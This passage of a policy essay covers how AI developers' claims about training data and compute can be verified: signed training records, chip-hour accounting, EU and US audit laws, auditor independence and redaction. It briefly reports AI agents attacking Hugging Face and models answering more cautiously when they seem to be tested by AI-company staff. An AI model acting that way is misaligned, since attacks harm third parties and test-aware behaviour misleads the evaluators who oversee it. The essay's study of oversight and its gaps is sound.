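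Synthetic data can carry the influence of another dataset into A1 itself. A lender with too few women's records could generate more with another model. If that generator had been trained on stolen records, some of what the generator learned would pass into the lender's model, even though the hash, the count and the training record would all be correct. A full chain would need a record of which model generated the synthetic entries, and that model's own training record. C2PA has a label for model-generated data, but it helps only if whoever generated the data attaches it.

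A model can also influence the data without generating any. For example, the lender could train a model on the stolen records, use it to pick the most useful 100,000 of a million lawful records, and then delete the model. Every record in A1 would be lawful, but the choice of records would depend on data that the lender had no right to use.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses one of these routes, undeclared updates in the middle of a run. Its software records a fingerprint of the weights before and after every step, along with a hash of the data used. The fingerprint after step 500 has to match the one before step 501, so an extra update between them would cause a mismatch. The software also replays randomly chosen steps to check that the declared data and procedure produced the new weights. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, it slowed training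 of the largest model by at most 19%.

The check begins at the first recorded step, and Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier has the complete starting weights. They also assume, to keep the software fast, that the developer can't extract or imitate the scrambled program that signs the records, even though it runs on the developer's own computer. This assumption is a weaker basis for trust than a key inside a chip, and a stricter version would rely on cryptographic proofs instead. Neither version would reveal a model that the developer trained on another machine and used to generate or select data.

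### Accounting for computing power

For very large models, evidence about chips and buildings could help to show that no major run has gone undeclared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI. It gives inspectors two separate tasks, confirming that the declared computing work was what its owner said and ruling out undeclared work. The second task means accounting for all the chips in known data centres and searching for hidden ones.

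The proposals for known data centres include security features inside the chips, devices that monitor the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure power use. Inspectors would add up the chip-hours used by the declared jobs and check whether they account for the data centre's total. A data centre with 1,000 chips provides 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the measurements are accurate to within 1%, up to 7,200 chip-hours could go unexplained. If a small fine-tuning run took one chip four and a half hours, a developer could do 1,600 undeclared runs in that time.

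Hiding the initial training of a frontier model would be much harder. A developer could hide a run of 10²⁶ operations on 20,000 chips within a 1% accounting error only if it had about two million chips. Accounting for computation therefore works much better for checking whether a developer has crossed the thresholds in the California and New York laws than for checking a claim about which books it used in fine-tuning.

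A developer could make more room for undeclared work by understating its efficiency. If a run used 40% of the chips' capacity but the developer declared 30%, the run would take only three quarters of the declared time, leaving the rest for other work. To catch this, inspectors would have to know how efficiently each job ought to run and how much power it should draw. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems and note that many of the devices they describe don't exist yet or haven't faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

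They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the easiest measures to introduce, since neither needs new technology, but say it is unclear how well either works.

Power meters would not show whether the lender had trained a second model. Its model trains in minutes on a single machine, and an employee could train another on a laptop. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller ones. A regulator would probably learn more from the lender's staff, contracts and internal messages than from its electricity use.

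## Who does the checking, and what access and powers do they have?

The possible verifiers are public regulators, notified bodies that certify products in the EU, private verifiers that a state approves, auditors that developers hire, and evaluators who work inside a developer's offices. Most of them examine whether a developer has suitable procedures and follows them, and few have to establish whether a particular figure is true. To question a developer's staff or read its internal messages, a verifier needs either a legal right or the developer's permission. A verifier that depends on permission usually sees less, and the developer may have a say in what it publishes.

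### Regulators and notified bodies in the EU

Under the AI Act, the lender will check its own system first. Credit assessment is a high-risk use, but Article 43 lets providers of such systems use "internal control", a procedure that involves no outside body. The lender will compare its system and documentation with the Act's requirements and sign a declaration of conformity. This self-attestation becomes compulsory on 2 December 2027.

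A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has approved to certify products. Among the stand-alone high-risk systems listed in the EU AI Act, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need a notified body. Their providers can avoid using one by fully applying the EU's harmonised standards, but those standards are late. High-risk AI built into products such as medical devices goes through the product's own approval procedure, which often involves a notified body.

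Under the EU AI Act, a provider chooses and pays its notified body. Annex VII gives the body full access to the training, validation and test data. The body can demand more evidence, run its own tests and, if no other check is sufficient, examine the trained model and its weights. A provider that needs a certificate can't legally put its system on the market without one. The body can later suspend or withdraw a certificate.

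Once the lender's system is in use, a public authority can check it, normally the national financial supervisor if the lender is regulated. Article 74 entitles the supervisor to the documentation and the training and test data, and to the source code if testing and auditing have proved insufficient. The supervisor could therefore count the women in the file without a zero-knowledge proof, but it would still need a training record or a replay to link that file to the model. It can also order the lender to correct or withdraw the system.

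The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and other information (Article 91). If these aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through an API or examine its source code, or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92). The EU appointed 60 such experts in June (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer for refusing access.

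### State audit laws in America

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on private auditors on 9 September 2026. He also called on the federal government to pass national rules (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

California's SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who introduced it. But the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and the criteria. The text sets no deadline for the first designation, although Stan reported that the state must certify the organisations by that date.

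Developers don't have to hire a designated verifier. A verifier may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency has to write procedures for suspending verifiers over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. The law gives verifiers no right of access to a developer's files. It also doesn't require them to publish their findings or report them to the state, and their annual reports cover only their own methods, governance and funding.

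A bad finding has no direct legal consequence. If somebody later sues over harm caused by the model, a court may take the audit into account but isn't bound by it. An early draft of the bill, described in the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. That would have given developers strong reasons to seek certification and to look for a lenient certifier.

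Legislators also narrowed what an audit covers. An earlier draft, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, allowed an audit to verify whether a model complied with state law or to assess it against an "advanced safety standard". The final law defines an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore approve a lender's procedure for testing its models without finding out whether the 81% is right.

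The second law regulates auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only auditors on a state registry may sell or conduct such audits from 1 January 2029. Auditors may not have a financial interest that would impair their independence, or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who meet their profession's standards are exempt from some of the requirements.

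Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed on 6 July 2026, is the only one of these state laws that requires developers to be audited. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the outcome.

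The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. But the developer can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. In the report, the auditor states whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy.

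Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that only the attorney general can enforce the Act, by suing. A bad report therefore doesn't trigger a penalty automatically. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue.

An Illinois auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which mainly requires the developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and report its risk assessments. The same section forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The auditor would therefore have grounds to check a published claim that a model can't help anyone build a weapon, but not a claim about the model's accuracy or the licences for its training data, unless that claim was relevant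 to catastrophic risk.

Developers may eventually be able to comply with a federal regime instead of state rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois will accept one only if it also requires independent audits, a condition that the equivalent rules in California and New York lack. In Virginia, which is at an earlier stage, the legislature has told a commission to recommend a law on licensing auditors, and a bill could follow in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

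### The White House Accord and the British roadmap

The federal commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work.

Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI audits, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Under the Accord, an independent committee of each company's board oversees the findings, but Desai thinks this helps only if assessors can report problems without pressure to soften them. The administration also promised a voluntary assessment scheme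 in a June executive order, but MLex (2026) reported in September that it was facing criticism for keeping the details private.

The British government has concentrated on the market for checking. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies offering AI assurance, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It estimated that this figure could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption were removed. Independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of the market. The government's website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, but the label doesn't withdraw the roadmap or commit the new government to it. The roadmap is a policy paper, so it can't give an auditor the right to enter a developer's office or read its files.

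### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would also have the right to publish their findings, subject to some redactions.

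According to Krywko, the aim was to make a slowdown verifiable, since Amodei was also urging the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. Verifying this would be difficult because the evaluators would have to establish that no faster work was going on elsewhere in the company.

An evaluator that works by invitation depends on the developer's agreement. The developer could presumably stop inviting one whose reports it disliked, but it can't turn away a regulator with a legal right to inspect it.

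This kind of checking relies on trusted people rather than a proof or a chip. An embedded evaluator can find things that are missing from signed records, for example by asking an engineer whether there was another training run or noticing that a team is using an unrecorded dataset. But outsiders can't repeat the evaluator's observations. Forty client banks could each check a cryptographic proof of the lender's test score, but if an evaluator vouched for the score instead, they would all have to trust the evaluator and trust that the redacted passages wouldn't have changed their minds.

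| Verifier | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it may see | What the public sees | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulator | Government or the EU | Mostly public funds or levies | Documents and data; source code in some cases | What confidentiality rules allow | Orders to correct or withdraw; fines |
| EU notified body | A member state approves it; the provider chooses it | Provider | Documents and data; weights as a last resort | Mainly whether there is a certificate | No certificate, so no legal sale |
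| Verifier under California's SB 813 | The state designates it; the client chooses it | Client | What the client agrees to show | What the client and verifier agree | Possible evidence in a lawsuit |
| Auditor under the Illinois Act | Developer | Developer | Everything reasonably necessary, perhaps without taking notes | A summary and a redacted report | The attorney general may sue |
| Embedded evaluator, as Amodei proposed | Developer, by agreement | No common rule | Much the same as the developer's own risk teams | The evaluator's findings, after redactions | Bad publicity |

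### Who can afford to be independent?

An auditor that depends on the developer for future work has a reason to approve its claims. Suppose an audit firm earns 2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep it as a client for four more years. If a bad report has a 50% chance of ending that relationship, it costs the firm 4 million on average. Suppose also that the firm would lose 40 million in other business if it were caught approving a false claim. A firm that cared only about money would then approve a false claim unless the chance of being caught were above 10%.

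The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, argues that reputation keeps accounting firms honest, since a single fraud can destroy a firm. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after signing off on the accounts of the energy company Enron. But that risk did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts, even though it had as much to lose as any firm.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit. A participating developer couldn't replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, so the auditor wouldn't risk losing the developer's business by being strict. This goes further than financial auditing, in which companies still choose their own auditors. But joining would be optional, so a developer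 that expected a bad report could stay out. Signed technical records could also help by making a misleading audit more likely to be exposed, because anyone who obtains a record years later can check it against the auditor's conclusion.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited about 30 AI companies, expects evaluators embedded in a company, with a desk and a badge, to make friends with staff and find it hard to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also thinks that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. That access makes friendships more likely, since an auditor who spends enough time with engineers to understand their work will probably get to know them well. Rotating evaluators would reduce the problem, but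 each new one would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

Thorough checking can also cost more than an independent organisation can afford. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. Stan reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR's conclusions were wrong, but when an inquiry depends on its subject's donations, the subject can limit how thorough it is. Fees paid to a clearinghouse would avoid this dependence, but Desai warns that very expensive audits would exclude smaller developers.

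### Who is competent to check?

Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law, told Capitol News Illinois that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the audits. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. The two may be talking about different kinds of work. An accountant can establish whether a developer followed its written safety procedure, but it takes a specialist to check whether a training program limits each record's influence, as differential privacy requires.

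Desai makes a similar distinction between technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to assess controls and evidence. She thinks audits need both because neither is qualified to assess everything. She welcomes a joint service from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, which combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Her complaint about the Accord is sound, but the accreditation and minimum qualifications she recommends would also suit an established firm like hers, so regulators should check that the requirements test skill and don't merely keep newcomers out.

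Even competent auditors may lack good tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest and bring different expertise, but describes reliable evaluations as notoriously difficult to construct. Krywko also reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that models given the same tasks tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company, though the effects were small on average. If an evaluator identifies itself during a test, a signed record of the result could therefore be genuine but slightly too favourable.

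A law can limit an audit so tightly that the audit achieves little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a lender could advertise that it had passed an independent audit when the auditor had looked only at its testing procedure.

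### The developers' case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors see and publish. Each additional person with access to the weights could leak them or have a password stolen. A published description of how a model helped a tester plan a cyberattack could help an attacker plan one too, so it is reasonable to delay publication until the developer has fixed the problem. Auditors who work for several companies could also reveal one company's methods to another, even without meaning to.

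The Illinois law reflects much of this argument. It allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Capitol News Illinois reports that concerns from Anthropic and others led to amendments on auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information. Large developers don't oppose outside checking in principle; OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law and both California laws, according to MLex. BSA, a software trade group, was more critical. It welcomed amendments that made SB 813 voluntary and removed a planned state commission, but still thought it premature for one state to create its own framework for verifiers.

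The main disagreement is over who decides what to redact. Amodei said that Anthropic would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but couldn't remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any such right defeats the purpose. Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. Readers can't tell from a redacted paragraph whether the company removed something because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

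Commitments could make redactions easier to check later. An Illinois auditor could send the attorney general a commitment to each paragraph of the full report on the day it signs the report. If a court later ordered the developer to disclose a redacted paragraph, the attorney general could confirm that nobody had changed it. The Act requires developers to keep the full report for as long as they deploy the model and for five years afterward, but without commitments, the state may have only the developer's word that the stored copy is the original.

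Technical attestation could reduce the conflict over secrecy in other ways. An auditor who isn't allowed to copy a dataset could ask to keep its hash and, the following year, compare it with the hash in a training record. A developer could also run the auditor's tests inside a TEE, as Schnabl and colleagues proposed, without giving the auditor access to its weights. But these methods work only for claims that a program can settle, so an auditor assessing whether senior staff take safety procedures seriously still has to talk to them.

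### Do any of these laws use technical attestation?

The AI Act, SB 813 and the audit clause of the Illinois Act neither require nor forbid technical attestation. The bill text of AB 1405 uses the word "attestation", but to refer to accountants' standards for giving a professional opinion.

Illinois comes closest in its wording, requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This format lets a program collect and compare claims from many developers, but it doesn't make the claims harder to fake. The legislature could also have required each summary to include hashes of the model and the test, and a signature from the mechanism that ran the test.

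SB 813 instead requires an organisation that applies for designation to describe the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. An applicant could propose zero-knowledge proofs or tests run inside TEEs, and the agency could approve them without a change in the law. The agency also has to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and these groups could help write the necessary technical rules.

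Technical evidence would fit into the AI Act in several places. A notified body that asks for further evidence could accept a signed training record. Under Article 42, a system is presumed to meet one of the data requirements if the provider trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting in which people will use it. To benefit from this, the lender has to show which data it used, and it could do so with chained records. The delayed harmonised standards are probably the most important route, because a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. If a standard on data quality accepted property attestation, the lender would know in advance that its record would be accepted.

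### What would a regulator need?

A regulator would have to define each claim precisely enough for a program to check. For a claim about the share of women in the training data, it would have to say how to count blank fields and duplicate records. It would also have to decide which evidence it accepts for which claims, and what error rate it tolerates. For example, it might accept a classifier's estimate from the weights as a reason to investigate, but require a signed count before approving the system. For TEEs, it would need to list the acceptable chips and say whether the lender may keep them in its own building.

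The regulator compares the measurements in signed records with reference values, which are the hashes of approved programs. Somebody has to read each counting, training or testing program, build it from its source code and add its hash to the approved list.

The regulator also has to keep the list up to date. Laminator uses four enclave programs. If each program needs a security update every month, and the regulator accepts three kinds of TEE with a different measurement on each, the regulator has to approve 4 × 12 × 3 = 144 new measurements a year. If it falls behind, lenders have to choose between running software with known flaws and producing records that the regulator rejects. When an approved program turns out to have a fault, the regulator also has to decide whether to keep accepting older records from it.

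Most of this work calls for staff that a financial supervisor may not have:

- Programmers who can read the measuring programs and reproduce their hashes.
- A cryptographer who can judge whether a proof system proves what its developer says it does.
- Somebody to follow chip makers' security notices and keep revocation lists up to date.
- Inspectors who can interview staff, contact borrowers and look for training runs that nobody recorded.

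Only the inspectors have to be in the same country as the lender. One public body could do the rest of the checking for all of the EU's financial supervisors, much as Birkholz and colleagues separate the party that evaluates evidence from the party that acts on it. Otherwise, up to 27 authorities would each have to read the same counting program, and a supervisor that hadn't yet approved last month's update to the program could reject a record that is valid in another country.
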